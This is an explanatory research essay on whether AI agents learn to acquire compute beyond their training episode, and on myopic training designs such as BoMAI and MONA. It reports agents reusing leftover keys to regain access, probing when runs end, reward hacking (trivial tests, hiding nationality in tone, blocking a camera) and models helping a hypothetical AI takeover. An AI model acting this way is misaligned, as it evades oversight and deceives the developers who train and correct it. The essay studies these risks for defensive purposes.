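The agents that regained access to OpenAI's internal service in July 2026 used keys that earlier agents had left behind. Suppose developers train the lorry agent on a long series of eight-hour episodes, and the machines it rents in one episode are still running when the next begins. Whether training teaches it to rent machines for its successors depends on how the training algorithm assigns credit, not on whether developers call each eight hours an "episode". Once the agent is at work, its belief about when the episode ends also matters. As before, figures without a named source are original calculations.

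### Two meanings of "episode"

Carlsmith distinguishes two things that people call an episode. The intuitive episode is a natural unit that developers reward and call an episode, such as a game of chess or a chat with a user. The incentivized episode is the span of time over which training directly pressures the model to care about consequences. If the way training changes the model can depend only on what happens within ten minutes of an action, the incentivized episode lasts at most ten minutes. It also can't be longer than the training run, since training that lasts from January to July can't penalise a model for ignoring what happens a year later.

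What a developer calls an episode can unintentionally differ from the span over which training gives a model an incentive to think ahead. As Carlsmith understands it, language models have an incentive to think beyond the next token, because their standard design lets work done at one token help with later ones, and training rewards them for using it that way. A developer who calls each prediction an episode, because the models learn by predicting the next token, could wrongly conclude that they have no such incentive.

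Carlsmith acknowledges that his definition also has an awkward case. Suppose a supervisor can predict perfectly how many gold coins an action will bring in by next week, and rewards the action today on that basis. The model gets the same training signal as it would if the supervisor waited a week and counted the coins. But Carlsmith counts only consequences that have already happened when training responds to them, so by his definition the incentivized episode ends today if the supervisor predicts the number of coins and next week if the supervisor waits to count them.

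A commenter on the online version of Carlsmith's text objected that the concept of the incentivized episode is confused, which makes some of his conclusions about beyond-episode goals invalid. The commenter allowed that the implications might be slight if the correction only means that something impossible by definition is instead rare. The perfect supervisor case gives the objection some support, because if two identical training signals can have incentivized episodes of different lengths, developers can't predict from the length alone what the signal will teach. Carlsmith says that people can't assume they know the incentivized episode for a given kind of training, and recommends examining the algorithm and running experiments.

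### An agent that plays against its past self

Carlsmith gives the example of an agent that chooses once a day between taking a reward of 1 for itself and giving a reward of 10 to the next day's agent. Its developers call each day an episode, but if training pressures the agent to give, the day is not the incentivized episode. Leaving rented machines running overnight is a similar choice, because today's agent does the work of getting them and tomorrow's agent benefits.

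In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) tested very simple agents in a game of this kind with smaller payoffs. At each step the agent cooperates or defects, and its reward depends on that choice and the one it made a step earlier.

| Previous action | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
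| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always gains half a unit now and loses a whole unit at the next step, so an agent that always defects averages −0.5, compared with 0 for one that always cooperates. The researchers set the discount factor to 0, so an agent as short-sighted as they intended should defect.

They first used a policy-gradient method, which makes an action more likely when a high reward follows it. These agents almost always learned to defect. With Carlsmith's payoffs, this happens because defecting always earns one unit more than cooperating would on the same day. Suppose the agent cooperates half the time, so that its average daily reward is 5.5. On a day after a gift, it gets 11 for defecting or 10 for cooperating. Both are above average, so training reinforces whichever action it took, but it reinforces defection more. On a day without a gift, it gets 1 for defecting or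 0 for cooperating. Both are below average, so training discourages either action, but it discourages cooperation more.

In a footnote, Carlsmith wonders whether the unexpectedly high rewards after a gift could reinforce cooperation, at least early on. This can happen by luck on a particular day, but not on average, because yesterday's gift adds the same amount to the reward for either of today's actions.

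#### How short-sighted algorithms came to cooperate

Q-learning, another standard method, can behave differently. In the version Krueger and colleagues used, the agent keeps a running average of the reward from each action. It usually picks the action with the higher average, but one time in ten it picks at random. In 10 of 30 runs, the agent ended up cooperating on most steps, typically 80–90% of them.

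The averages are misleading because they mix the effect of an action with the circumstances in which the agent tends to take it. While the agent usually cooperates, an occasional defection earns 0.5 and raises defection's average. Once defection has the higher average, the agent defects repeatedly and earns −0.5 each time after the first. Defection's average then falls until cooperation's is higher again. In the cooperative runs both averages stayed close to −0.07, and the pattern persisted when the researchers extended the runs to 50,000 steps.

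This result is fragile. Krueger and colleagues got it only by giving each agent an invented memory of a bad experience with defecting and starting it in the state that follows cooperation. Without this setup, the agents always learned to defect. So the experiment shows that setting γ to 0 doesn't guarantee short-sighted behaviour, but it gives little reason to think that such failures are common.

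Population-based training is a more practical worry. Developers train many agents in parallel and, at regular intervals, overwrite the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Krueger and colleagues found that this could produce high levels of cooperation even though each agent's own learning algorithm had γ = 0. The effect needed large populations, which contain more outliers to select from, and short intervals, which make selection more frequent.

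They suggest two mechanisms. The first is that selection can operate over a longer horizon than the agents' own. An agent that cooperates throughout an interval benefits from its earlier cooperation at the last step, which is the step that counts for selection. This doesn't explain why cooperation also appeared when the interval was a single step. In that case, selection probably works through a correlation. An agent that cooperates now probably also cooperated at the previous step, so cooperators tend to have higher rewards.

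The developers of the lorry agent could do something similar by accident. Suppose they train twenty versions for a week and keep whichever has the cheapest plan on Friday. A version that spent Monday to Thursday accumulating rented machines would have an advantage, even though each day was a separate episode with its own reward. Carlsmith expects this kind of selection to be weaker than the pressure from the learning algorithm itself, at least in some cases. That seems reasonable if developers choose among twenty versions once, but less so if they choose every few minutes.

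#### Moving agents between environments

Krueger and colleagues also tested a remedy called context swapping, which rotates the agents through separate copies of the environment so that each agent's investment benefits whichever agent arrives next. In the cooperation game, this reduced cooperation almost to the level seen without selection. The main exceptions were small populations with very short intervals, where agents still cooperated on up to 20% of steps. With context swapping, no Q-learning agent cooperated most of the time.

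In their simulation of a news service, adding population-based training made the recommendation systems more accurate, but also made them change readers' interests faster and further. Context swapping had no significant effect on these changes. The researchers think it was unsuited to this simulation because the copies of the service diverge, so what works in one may not work in another.

Developers who can close the lorry agent's cloud account after every episode don't need to swap anything, since no machines are left for a successor to inherit. Swapping is more useful for effects that developers can't reset.

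### When a time-out is only an interruption

Even if developers reset everything, they have to decide what the training algorithm should assume about the time after the reset. Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017), in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, compare two options. The algorithm can treat a time-out as the end of the task, after which there is no more reward, or as an interruption, in which case it adds an estimate of the reward the agent would have gone on to collect.

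The difference can be seen on a small grid where an episode lasts three moves. One corner is worth 50, the opposite corner is worth 20, and each move subtracts 1. An agent that treats the time-out as the end, and can see how many moves it has left, goes to the nearer corner if it can arrive in time and otherwise stays where it is. An agent trained with estimates of the reward available after the time-out learns to head for the more valuable corner, however far away it is.

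Agents can learn to pursue a goal that they have no time to reach in the current episode. In other episodes, the agent started closer to the valuable corner and learned the value of the squares near it. Updates to its estimates then spread that value back, square by square, to squares more than three moves from the corner. The same method taught a simulated one-legged robot to hop for at least a million steps, about two hours, although no training episode lasted longer than 200 steps. When the researchers instead made the time limit a real ending and told the robot how much time was left, it learned to fling itself forward at the last moment and fall over.

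How the algorithm treats a time-out has a large effect on the incentive to get compute late in an episode. Suppose an agent produces one unit an hour, discounts with a half-life of one day, and can become ten times as fast by stopping for an hour to get more compute. If the task went on indefinitely, its future output would be worth about 35 units at its present speed and 346 at the higher speed. If the agent stops for the last hour of the episode, it gives up one unit. It gets nothing in return if the time-out counts as the end of the task, but gains about 312 units if the algorithm adds an estimate of later reward.

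The agent would then learn to keep buying machines right up to the time-out, even if the developers switch them off right after, because the estimate is for what would happen if the episode continued. For the estimate to be accurate, the agent needs some experience of working with extra machines earlier in an episode, but it doesn't need an episode longer than eight hours.

Like Carlsmith's perfect supervisor, the estimate lets training respond to consequences that haven't happened yet. Pardo and colleagues recommend it for tasks that continue after training, which is plainly right for a hopping robot. But developers who rely on a time limit to keep an agent's concerns short-term should treat every time-out as the end of the task.

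They should also let the agent see how much time is left. On the same grid, an agent that treated time-outs as endings but couldn't see how many moves it had left always set off for the nearest goal, even with too little time to get there. To such an agent, endings seem random, and how often they seem to happen in a given position depends on the agent's own behavior. For example, if it stays in its starting position for whole episodes of 100 steps, it sees an episode end there once every 100 steps, but if it always leaves at once, it never sees one end there.

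### How long agents think they have

After training, an agent has to work out which of its actions belong to the current episode. Mallen's Redwood Research essay *Fitness-Seekers* defines an episode as a set of actions that share a reward, which may not match a single transcript. If developers train a model to check its own work and reward the checking separately, doing the work and checking it are two episodes, even in one conversation. Many transcripts form one episode if a single reward depends on all of them.

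Mallen thinks a key question is how long a reward-seeking model believes its episode is once it has access to anything dangerous. The model's estimate may have little to do with how long the job lasts. Some models might act as though they were in training whatever the evidence, by imagining the most likely way that could be true. If all of such a model's training episodes lasted an hour, it might treat a month-long job as a series of hour-long episodes. Other models would give less weight to reward and more to their other motives as they became more confident that training was over. Mallen thinks training somewhat favours models that always assume they are in training, because they never slack off in training by mistake, but he is unsure how strong this pressure is.

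#### Misjudged time

Current agents often misjudge time, and their errors depend heavily on what information they have. *AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested Anthropic's Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra on 222 tasks. When asked beforehand how long a task would take them, all three usually overestimated. Sol's forecasts averaged about three times the actual time, and the other two models' forecasts averaged about 1.3 to 1.4 times.

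The agents were good at estimating afterwards how long a task had taken if the record of their work still contained time stamps and similar clues. With these clues, Sol's typical error was only 7%. Without them, Sol's estimates were typically wrong by a factor of 5.4, and those of the other two agents by a factor of about 2.6.

*Can LLMs Perceive Time?* (Garikaparthi, 2026) found similar problems in older models. Its explanation is that models learn from training data how long a job takes people, but have no access to their own speed or to the time that passes while they write. GPT-4o gave 30 seconds as the time it had spent on multi-step tasks that had taken ten minutes. However, *Discrete Minds in a Continuous World* (2025) reports that models can connect the number of tokens they have produced with the time that has passed.

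These errors can change whether an agent acquires compute. The agent that can stop for an hour to become ten times as fast saves time by doing so only if the job would otherwise take more than 67 minutes. If it expects a 30-minute job to take 90 minutes, it will acquire compute it doesn't need and finish after 63 minutes.

An agent can also stop work too early because it wrongly believes it is running out of context. A model's context is the text it can take into account at once, and it holds a limited number of tokens. According to Fortune (2025), researchers at Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 cut corners or left tasks unfinished when it believed it was close to this limit, even with plenty of space left. The model's estimates of its remaining tokens were very precise but consistently too low.

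Cognition fixed this by switching on a mode that allows a million tokens while capping actual use at 200,000, after which the model behaved normally. The evidence is one company's experience with a year-old model, but it indicates that the model's belief about its limit affected its behaviour separately from the limit itself. A developer could do the reverse and tell an agent that it has less time than it really has. This would reduce the agent's incentive to make purchases that take a long time to become useful, but it would also leave more work unfinished, and it would stop working if the agent learned to check how much time it had.

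#### Knowing the time and using it

An agent may know how much time it has but disregard it. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko also asked the agents to work for a set period, from about a minute to 60 hours, with a clock available. Astra finished within 5% of the requested time in 63% of runs, Sol in 39% and Fable 5.1 in only 4%. When the requested time was 16 times longer, Astra worked about 12 times as long and Fable less than twice as long. Fable mostly stopped when it thought the task was done, so its poor score is little evidence about its sense of time.

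Astra kept to the schedule but didn't always work for the whole time. The researchers read the records of 49 runs on practical tasks that it had finished on time. It was still making progress near the end in 11 of them, it rechecked earlier work in 24, and in the other 14 it apparently finished early and put itself to sleep until the time was up. An agent that sleeps through its spare hours has no use for more processors during those hours. The calculations in earlier sections assume an agent that wants as much output as its horizon allows, and on many tasks today's agents don't fit that description. Fable came closer on open-ended work, where there is always more to improve, and its working time there responded much more strongly to the request.

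Some agents try to find out when they will stop. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko cite a public investigation of agents, apparently from internal OpenAI runs, that used an outside "heartbeat" signal to probe when their runs would end.

### An ending the agent can't predict

If an agent doesn't know when its episode will end, the simplest case is a fixed chance *h* of ending at each step. This affects the agent's choices exactly as a discount factor of γ = 1 − h would. The same thresholds therefore apply as for discounting, and the risk of a sudden ending deters a five-minute rental only if the episode is likely to end within a couple of minutes.

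If the agent doesn't know *h*, however, its effective discount rate falls as the episode continues. Suppose it thinks *h* is equally likely to be 50% or 1% an hour. At the start, it puts the chance that the episode ends in the next hour at 25.5%. If the episode is still running after two hours, the higher figure looks less likely, and its estimate for the next hour falls to 11%. After five hours the estimate is 2.6%, and after ten it is 1.1%.

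With a smoother spread of possibilities, this produces a familiar formula. If the rate at which the episode might end follows an exponential distribution with mean *k*, the chance that the episode is still running after time *t* is

1/(1 + kt).

With *k* equal to one per day, these are the weights of the hyperbolic discounter that kept postponing its purchase. But an agent that gets these weights from uncertainty makes the purchase on the day it planned to. After *m* days without an ending, its weights for later dates are proportional to 1/(1 + t + m), because it has taken into account that it is still running. Miller and Yampolskiy's agent would have had to rewrite itself to follow the same schedule.

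#### Ninety-five per cent sure of one hour

A small chance of a very long episode can outweigh a large chance of a short one. Suppose an agent sees a 95% chance that its episode will last one hour and a 5% chance that it will last 720 hours, or thirty days. It produces one unit an hour and can become ten times as fast by stopping for two hours. It maximizes expected output.

| Plan | Output if the episode lasts 1 hour | Output if it lasts 720 hours | Expected output |
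|---|---|---|---|
| Never buy | 1 | 720 | 37.0 |
| Buy at once | 0 | 7,180 | 359.0 |
| Work for an hour, then buy if still running | 1 | 7,171 | 359.5 |

Buying at once is almost ten times better than never buying, even though the agent is 95% sure that the episode will end before the machines are ready. If *p* is the chance of the long episode, never buying is better only if 1 − p > 6,460p, that is, if p is below about 1 in 6,500. The agent would have to be about 99.98% sure that the episode will be short, and developers can't easily make an agent that sure of anything about its own situation.

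The best of the three plans is to wait. Working for the first hour gains one unit in the likely case of a short episode and loses nine in the unlikely case of a long one, so waiting is better whenever the chance of a long episode is below 10%. Developers would normally watch this agent for only an hour, so it would look harmless to them. It would never try to acquire anything in a one-hour test, however many they ran, but it would begin as soon as a run went past the hour.

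#### Capping the reward

These results depend on the agent's reward rising with its output without limit. Suppose instead that its reward stops rising at 10 units per episode. The expected value of never buying is then 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 10 = 1.45, and that of buying at once is 0.05 × 10 = 0.5, so the agent doesn't buy at once. The same is true for any cap below 739 units. If the cap is at most 720 units, waiting an hour and then buying is no better than never buying, since the agent reaches the cap either way.

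Such caps may be common. Mallen describes a single reward at the end of the episode as standard practice for language models. If that reward is a score between 0 and 1, the most the model can earn is 1, however long the episode lasts. The lorry agent's score is also capped, because there is a cheapest possible plan.

A cap works less well if longer episodes come with bigger jobs. Suppose the month-long job is too large to finish without more compute, and an unfinished job earns nothing. The agent would still do the hour's work first, but if the episode then continued, it would need the extra compute to earn its reward. Scoring the agent on its output per hour is an even weaker limit. Under that scoring, an agent that never buys compute scores 1 and one that buys at once scores only about 0.5, but one that works for an hour and then buys scores about 1.45.

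### Rewards that arrive after the episode

Developers can also extend an episode after it has ended. They might reward the lorry agent at once, using their best guess about its plan, and correct the reward a month later when the fuel bills arrive. Some people in online discussions of training advanced AI have argued that companies will do this by default, because it teaches a model to plan for the long run without slowing training. One worry is that the model would come to care about outcomes months away.

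For this to work, developers must record what the agent did, trace later results to particular actions, and use the corrected rewards to train the same model or one built from it. The incentivized episode then lasts until the final correction, even if people still call the eight-hour period an episode.

Whether this strengthens the incentive to acquire compute depends on what the corrections measure. If they only make the grade more accurate for the plan the agent handed in after eight hours, the agent has no more time to use extra machines, and machines that take three weeks to arrive are still useless to it. If they also reward improvements made later, the agent has a reason to leave machines running or order some for the following month.

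Corrections could also reduce the incentive to take compute without permission. In the earlier example, the eight-hour agent produced 79 units by taking someone else's machines and 44 by asking first. If the developers cancel its reward whenever they discover a theft, asking first has the higher expected reward once the chance of discovery is above about 44%. This works only if the agent cares about the corrected reward rather than the number recorded when the episode ends.

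#### Rewards from someone else

An agent might expect a later reward from a party other than its developers. Mallen speculates that some reward-seeking models might expect future AI systems to take over and reward earlier models that helped them. Such a model could behave like a schemer, even though it wants only reward for its current actions. It could help by acquiring compute and leaving it for the later system.

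This requires the model to value reward for its present actions no matter when the reward arrives, which an agent with a fixed deadline does not do. The model must also expect the later system to succeed, to have records of what the model did, and to keep a promise that nobody can enforce. Mallen notes that a system that had already taken over would need very few of its resources to give the reward. However, developers can delete the records. Mallen suggests this for models that monitor other models, so that nobody can later retrain on the monitor's decisions. He is unsure how a monitor would weigh other ways of rewarding it that take more resources.

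A cap on reward is also useful here if the model must give up its present reward to help the later system. A model that expects 0.9 out of a possible 1 for honest work would have to be more than 90% sure of the later reward to choose helping instead. If it can help without giving up any reward, even a little confidence in the later reward could be enough.

Carlsmith has suggested a variant that works on a model with a short horizon. The model might believe that it is in a simulation run by an AI system that has taken over and wants to encourage such models to help. The reward for helping would then come within the current episode, so shortening the episode would not remove the incentive. The model would need to find the simulation likely enough to risk the reward its developers are offering, and to guess correctly what the simulator wants.

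## Reinforcement learning set-ups designed to be myopic

An eight-hour episode gives the lorry agent plenty of time to rent processors and use them. Developers could instead train it by crediting each action only for its almost immediate effects, which researchers call myopic training. Their proposed designs differ in how much of the incentive to acquire compute they remove and how much they reduce the agent's ability. As before, figures without a named source are original calculations.

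### Rewarding one step at a time

The simplest design sets the discount factor γ to 0, so training reinforces an action only for its immediate result. Suppose developers score the lorry agent after every command by how much that command lowered the cost of the agent's best plan. Renting a hundred processors doesn't itself lower that cost, so training doesn't reinforce the command, however much the processors would help with the next one. The same is true of any acquisition that helps only a step later.

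An agent trained myopically still has an incentive to acquire compute if one action can both obtain the compute and use it. The agent could write a single script that rents the processors, runs its route-finding program on them and returns the plan. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper on myopic training, defines a step as ending when the agent receives a reward or a response it could react to. By that definition, the whole script is one step even if it runs for hours, so the agent gets full credit for the better plan that the extra compute produces.

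A two-minute limit on each command would keep single-step training from reinforcing the rental of processors if they take five minutes to arrive, because the agent would have to order them and use them in separate commands. When developers limited only the number of steps, the same time limit gave the agent more reason to rent. The time limit doesn't rule out calls to an outside model, which can answer within seconds, so single-step training will still reinforce buying help from other models whenever that help improves the plan.

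Single-step reward makes the agent much less capable, because it is a poor way to teach preparation. Reading the delivery records doesn't shorten any route, so the agent gets no credit for that either, unless it reads them in the same command as the search. Single-step reward suits tasks that can be completed in one answer.

Developers can get around this by rewarding each action for its resemblance to what a person would do. If the person reads the records first, the agent learns to do the same. Hubinger and a co-author point out in *Open Problems in Myopia* that such an agent would never imitate badly now to make its later imitation easier. It would rent processors about as often as the person would, so developers could predict its demand for compute fairly well. However, it would have trouble outperforming the person, and the paper warns that an imperfect imitation could be unsafe.

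Setting γ to 0 also limits only what the learning algorithm itself reinforces. In Krueger and colleagues' experiments, selection among agents sometimes favoured those that invested in later steps, even though every agent had γ = 0.

### A sealed room

*Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) describes an agent that plans over a whole episode but is cut off from the outside world. The agent, Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence (BoMAI), chooses its actions to maximise its reward for the current episode only. It runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. It prints text on a screen, and the operator types replies and enters rewards between 0 and 1. If the operator presses the button that opens the door, the episode ends before the door opens, and the agent gets no reward for the remaining steps.

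If the lorry agent were in this room, it could not contact a cloud provider. It might persuade the operator to rent a thousand GPUs, but the operator could do so only after leaving the room. By then all the rewards for the episode would be fixed, so outside processors would be useless to the agent.

The short episode would not achieve this without the seal, because an agent with an internet connection could rent processors in five minutes and use them for the rest of its eight hours. With the seal, the length of the episode hardly matters, because no outside processor could affect the reward even in a month-long episode. The seal works only if the agent ignores later episodes, since an agent that cared about tomorrow's episode could gain by persuading the operator to come back with a faster computer.

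#### What the theorem assumes

The agent also has to understand its situation, which it learns about from experience. Cohen and colleagues describe two beliefs that would fit that experience equally well. The agent might believe that its reward is the number the operator enters or the number stored in the computer's memory. The two numbers match unless someone tampers with the memory. But an agent with the second belief might try to change the stored number by tricking the operator into starting a process after leaving the room. Outside computers could then be useful to it again.

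The remedy is to make such beliefs improbable from the start. The agent represents each possible world as a program that can use only ℓ cells of memory during an episode but unlimited memory between episodes. Each program's initial probability is proportional to β^ℓ, where β lies between 0 and 1. With β = 0.5, for example, every extra cell halves the probability. A program that treats the outside world as frozen until the door opens only has to track the room, so it should need fewer cells.

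The safety theorem rests on two main assumptions:

- The true world is among the possibilities the agent considers, and so is the true behaviour of a human mentor, who sometimes chooses the agent's actions so that it can learn.
- Any sufficiently accurate program needs more memory than the true one if it makes an episode's rewards depend on outside events that the agent caused during that episode.

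Cohen and colleagues also assume that nobody has tampered with the computer. They then prove that, as β approaches 0, the probability approaches 1 that from some episode onwards the agent plans only with harmless models of the world. The theorem doesn't give the number of episodes this takes. For earlier episodes, they argue informally that the agent will learn early on that opening the door stops its reward, well before it knows enough about the outside world to make elaborate plans there.

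They offer some preliminary evidence for the memory assumption from existing neural networks trained on ten standard control tasks. The networks for larger environments were generally wider. The widest layer had 20 units for an environment described by 2 numbers, and 400 and 1,600 units for two environments described by 24. The fourfold difference between those last two suggests that width also depends on difficulty, so the evidence is weak.

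#### What the room leaves and what it costs

BoMAI considers so many possible worlds that no real computer could run it. Like the ideal planner in Benson-Tilsen and Soares' model, it reasons instantly, so more compute would not speed it up. A practical version would take time to reason, so it might seek more of the processing power inside the room. The theorem doesn't cover such a version, but the sealed room would still limit how much compute it could get.

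The proposed room has concrete walls separated by near-vacuum, a metal cage to block radio signals, and explosives that go off if the vacuum fails. Cohen and colleagues think a nation or a large company could afford it. Losing access to the world is probably a bigger drawback than the price, since the agent could not check live traffic or run experiments on other machines. It could still give valuable advice. Cohen and colleagues prove that BoMAI eventually earns at least as much reward as its human mentor, and they expect it to earn far more. But it earns that reward by convincing the operator, so its advice will be correct only to the extent that the operator can recognise correct advice.

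### Rewarding a forecast instead of a result

Most useful agents need to interact with the outside world. MONA (Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval) lets an agent do this but excludes the later results of its actions from training. An overseer, either a person or another model, forecasts how useful each action will be, and the agent immediately receives a reward based on that forecast.

Ordinary training looks for the action with the highest expected return, which includes later rewards. MONA looks for the action with the highest value of

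r₀ + A₀.

Here r₀ is the immediate reward and A₀ is the overseer's approval, an estimate of how much the action improves the agent's later prospects. The overseer must not base this estimate on what the action led to.

Farquhar and colleagues prove that a MONA agent choosing an action has an incentive to influence the current state, reward and approval, but not later ones. So it can still gain by misleading the overseer about that action.

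Suppose the lorry agent works in two steps. In the first, it can rent processors, for a fee that reduces its reward by 1, or do nothing. In the second, it searches for routes, which earns a reward of 10 with the processors and 4 without them. The agent does not discount later rewards.

| Training | Credit for renting in step 1 | Credit for not renting | What the agent learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | −1 + 10 = 9 | 0 + 4 = 4 | To rent |
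| Ordinary, and the overseer deducts 3 for renting | −1 − 3 + 10 = 6 | 0 + 4 = 4 | To rent |
| MONA, and the overseer forecasts a gain of 6 | −1 + 6 = 5 | 0 | To rent |
| MONA, and the overseer sees no use for the processors | −1 | 0 | Not to rent |
| MONA, and the overseer deducts 3 for renting | −1 − 3 = −4 | 0 | Not to rent |

Under ordinary training, the overseer would have to deduct more than 5 to deter the agent, because the agent weighs disapproval against the later gain. MONA excludes the later gain, so the agent rents only if the overseer's forecast is higher than the fee.

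If the processors were free and the overseer had no opinion about them, both choices would earn 0 in the first step. Filan (2025) raised this kind of tie in a podcast interview with David Lindner, one of MONA's developers. When harmful and harmless first steps earn the same reward, much depends on which one the model is inclined to try. Lindner replied that the preparations for a harmful plan usually look a little strange, so a realistic overseer will rate them slightly lower. In the example, a deduction of 0.1 would break the tie under MONA, whereas ordinary training would need a deduction of more than 6.

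MONA doesn't discourage the agent from using processors it already has, because using them in the second step earns 10 immediately. It also doesn't stop the agent from renting and using processors in a single command, which would earn 9 instead of 4. Farquhar and colleagues therefore advise developers to make each step too small to have an unacceptably dangerous effect.

### How MONA performed in experiments

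The team's experiments tested what Farquhar and colleagues call multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent takes some actions so that later ones receive an undeserved reward. None of the experiments involved acquiring compute, but renting processors is similar in that the benefit of the early action comes only later.

In the first experiment, Google's language model Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to solve it. The first step earned reward for correct tests, and the second for code that passed them. After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent was writing the same trivial test ten times. For a sorting problem, it tested only an already sorted list, and its program returned the list unchanged. The MONA agent scored lower on the measured reward, but its code did better on tests it had not written. The team trained ten agents with each method.

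Part of this success came from the grader. Lindner told Filan that the model grading the tests was instructed to check correctness but probably also gave higher scores to thorough tests, and that the team never tried a grader that scored only correctness. MONA didn't prevent cheating within the second step, where the agent sometimes wrote code that listed the expected answer to every test. The team discouraged this with a penalty for long programs.

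In the second experiment, the agent rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it after reading only the rewritten version. Another model penalised any mention of nationality in the rewritten text. The team invented the data so that the correct decision matched the applicant's finances 70% of the time and their nationality every time. With a reward of 1 for a correct decision and −1 for a wrong one, an agent that ignored nationality could average at most 0.4.

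Ordinary agents exceeded this limit without setting off the monitor. They described English applicants, who should be rejected according to the data, in more negative terms than Welsh ones, and then based their decisions on the tone. When the researchers swapped the nationalities, the ordinary agents' performance fell sharply. The MONA agents scored about 0.4 with or without the swap. The monitor seems to have had little effect. The team once accidentally reversed the monitor's penalty, so that it rewarded mentions of nationality, and the ordinary agents still hid the information in the tone.

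The third experiment is the closest to an investment in compute. An agent on a small grid earns 1 point for pushing a box into a hole, and a camera ends the episode when it detects this. But the agent can block the camera with one box and then push both boxes into the hole. Blocking the camera earns no immediate reward, and the agent loses 0.01 points with every move. An agent trained to look far ahead learned to block the camera, while a MONA agent pushed in one box as intended. MONA training also stopped an agent that had already learned to block the camera from doing so.

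This experiment also shows why approval is needed. Without it, the agent had to look further ahead to learn the task at all. With very inaccurate approval, the agent also needed a longer horizon, but at some horizons it still usually did the task without cheating.

In another experiment, Farquhar and colleagues expected ordinary training to teach two bidding agents to take turns winning auctions at very low prices, and expected MONA to prevent this. The agents experimented with secret signals, but neither method produced lasting cooperation, so the experiment could not show whether MONA prevents it.

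### How the overseer can bring the incentive back

Approval is supposed to restore the agent's ability to prepare, and acquiring compute is a form of preparation. Farquhar and colleagues prove that a MONA agent behaves optimally if the overseer's approval of each action equals the future reward that the best possible plan would collect after that action. Such an agent would rent processors exactly when an ideal far-sighted agent would. In the two-step example, the overseer's forecast of 6 was correct, and renting came out ahead by 5, the same margin as under ordinary training.

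How much of the incentive returns depends on how the overseer makes the forecast. Farquhar and colleagues describe several methods, which would treat a request for a hundred processors differently:

- The overseer imagines finishing the task personally, and approves the processors only if they would know how to use them.
- The overseer estimates how useful the processors would be to the agent, without seeing what it goes on to do. The main experiments used this kind of approval.
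- The overseer asks a prediction market, whose traders might expect a high score without caring whether the agent earns it honestly.
- The overseer runs the rest of the task and approves the processors if the score turns out to be high.

The last method undoes most of the benefit of myopic training. In another test with loan applications, the researchers gave each rewritten application to a model that was no longer learning and used that model's decision to set the approval. The agent again learned to signal nationality through tone, even though its training was myopic. If the lorry agent's overseer waited to see how the rented processors affected the final plan, the agent would likewise get credit for the processors' results.

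#### Ngo's objection

An overseer who never sees the results of an action still has to imagine them. The AI researcher Richard Ngo argued in 2020 that an agent can exploit this, and Filan put the argument to Lindner. Suppose an AI system writes a book one paragraph at a time, and a person approves or rejects each paragraph by imagining the finished book. If the person pictures a bestseller and doesn't notice that it will be propaganda for AI, they approve the first paragraph. The system then has reason to plan a whole book of propaganda, even though it is rewarded for one paragraph at a time.

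Similarly, an overseer might approve a thousand GPUs because they imagine cheaper deliveries, without considering what else the agent could do with the GPUs.

One reply in the online debate about Ngo's argument was that mistakes in approval are less dangerous than mistakes in reward. Rewarding an agent for cheap deliveries reinforces any plan that achieves them, including plans that nobody foresaw. If an agent starts breaking into a data centre, an overseer can disapprove even if the break-in would make deliveries cheaper. Critics answered that an attentive overseer could punish the same break-in under ordinary training. They were right, but under ordinary training the punishment would have to outweigh everything the agent could gain later. In the two-step example, a deduction of 3 deterred the MONA agent but not the ordinarily trained one.

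Another reply was that a dangerous plan needs approval for many separate steps, so the overseer has a chance to stop it at each one. The critics objected that these judgements are not independent, because the overseer evaluates each step by whether it will lead to the same attractive outcome. This reply is especially weak for compute, since renting a large cluster may take only one approval.

Imitation avoids the objection more directly. The overseer works out what they would do and scores the agent on how closely it matches, without judging how well the agent's action will work. The agent therefore gains nothing by making the future look attractive. But it can't do much better than its overseer, so developers who want a very capable agent need an even more capable overseer. Some researchers hope to create one by giving a person many AI assistants.

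Ngo's objection seems right about compute. Overseers already know that processors are useful, so an agent doesn't need to fool them into approving more. MONA protects best against acquisitions whose purpose the overseer doesn't see, such as hiding a few machines for later, and hardly at all against ordinary rentals. Developers may want such rentals, but an overseer who judges one request at a time could approve a hundred reasonable ones that add up to more than anyone would have approved at once.

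### What myopic training costs

A MONA agent will usually earn less reward than one with ordinary training, because it doesn't learn strategies whose value its overseer can't see. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a move the Go program AlphaGo played against the champion Lee Sedol. Top players at first thought it was a blunder and later called it brilliant. A MONA agent with those players as overseers would probably not have learned it. If the lorry agent discovered an unusual way to use a thousand processors, it would not learn to rent them unless the overseer expected the method to work.

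Judging every step also takes the overseer a lot of time. A person who spent 30 seconds on each of the lorry agent's 960 steps would need eight hours for every training episode, and training can take many thousands of episodes. Developers would have to use models as overseers for most of this work, as the team did in its language-model experiments.

Developers can recover some of the lost ability by counting the actual rewards of the next *M* steps in full and relying on approval only after that. In the grid experiment, a longer horizon tended to improve performance but also made the agent more likely to block the camera. Developers of the lorry agent would face a similar trade-off. Suppose the agent can acquire processors that break even after 40 steps. With a 30-step horizon, it would acquire them only if the overseer approved, but with a 50-step horizon, it would acquire them without approval.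 Because the 50 steps always start from the present, it might keep acquiring more, like the agent with the rolling 30-day horizon.

Farquhar and colleagues propose MONA for later systems whose mistakes people might not be able to detect. They don't recommend it for current systems, which they think developers can still correct by noticing bad behaviour and adjusting the reward. Carlsmith raises the more basic question of whether developers need to train models to pursue long-term goals at all.

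### Models that care about one action

MONA changes what training rewards, and the Redwood Research essay *Fitness-Seekers* (Mallen) considers a goal that a model might learn from such training. A "return-on-the-action seeker" wants its current action to have the highest possible return, which is the total that determines how strongly training reinforces that action. An on-episode reward seeker wants high reward over the whole episode.

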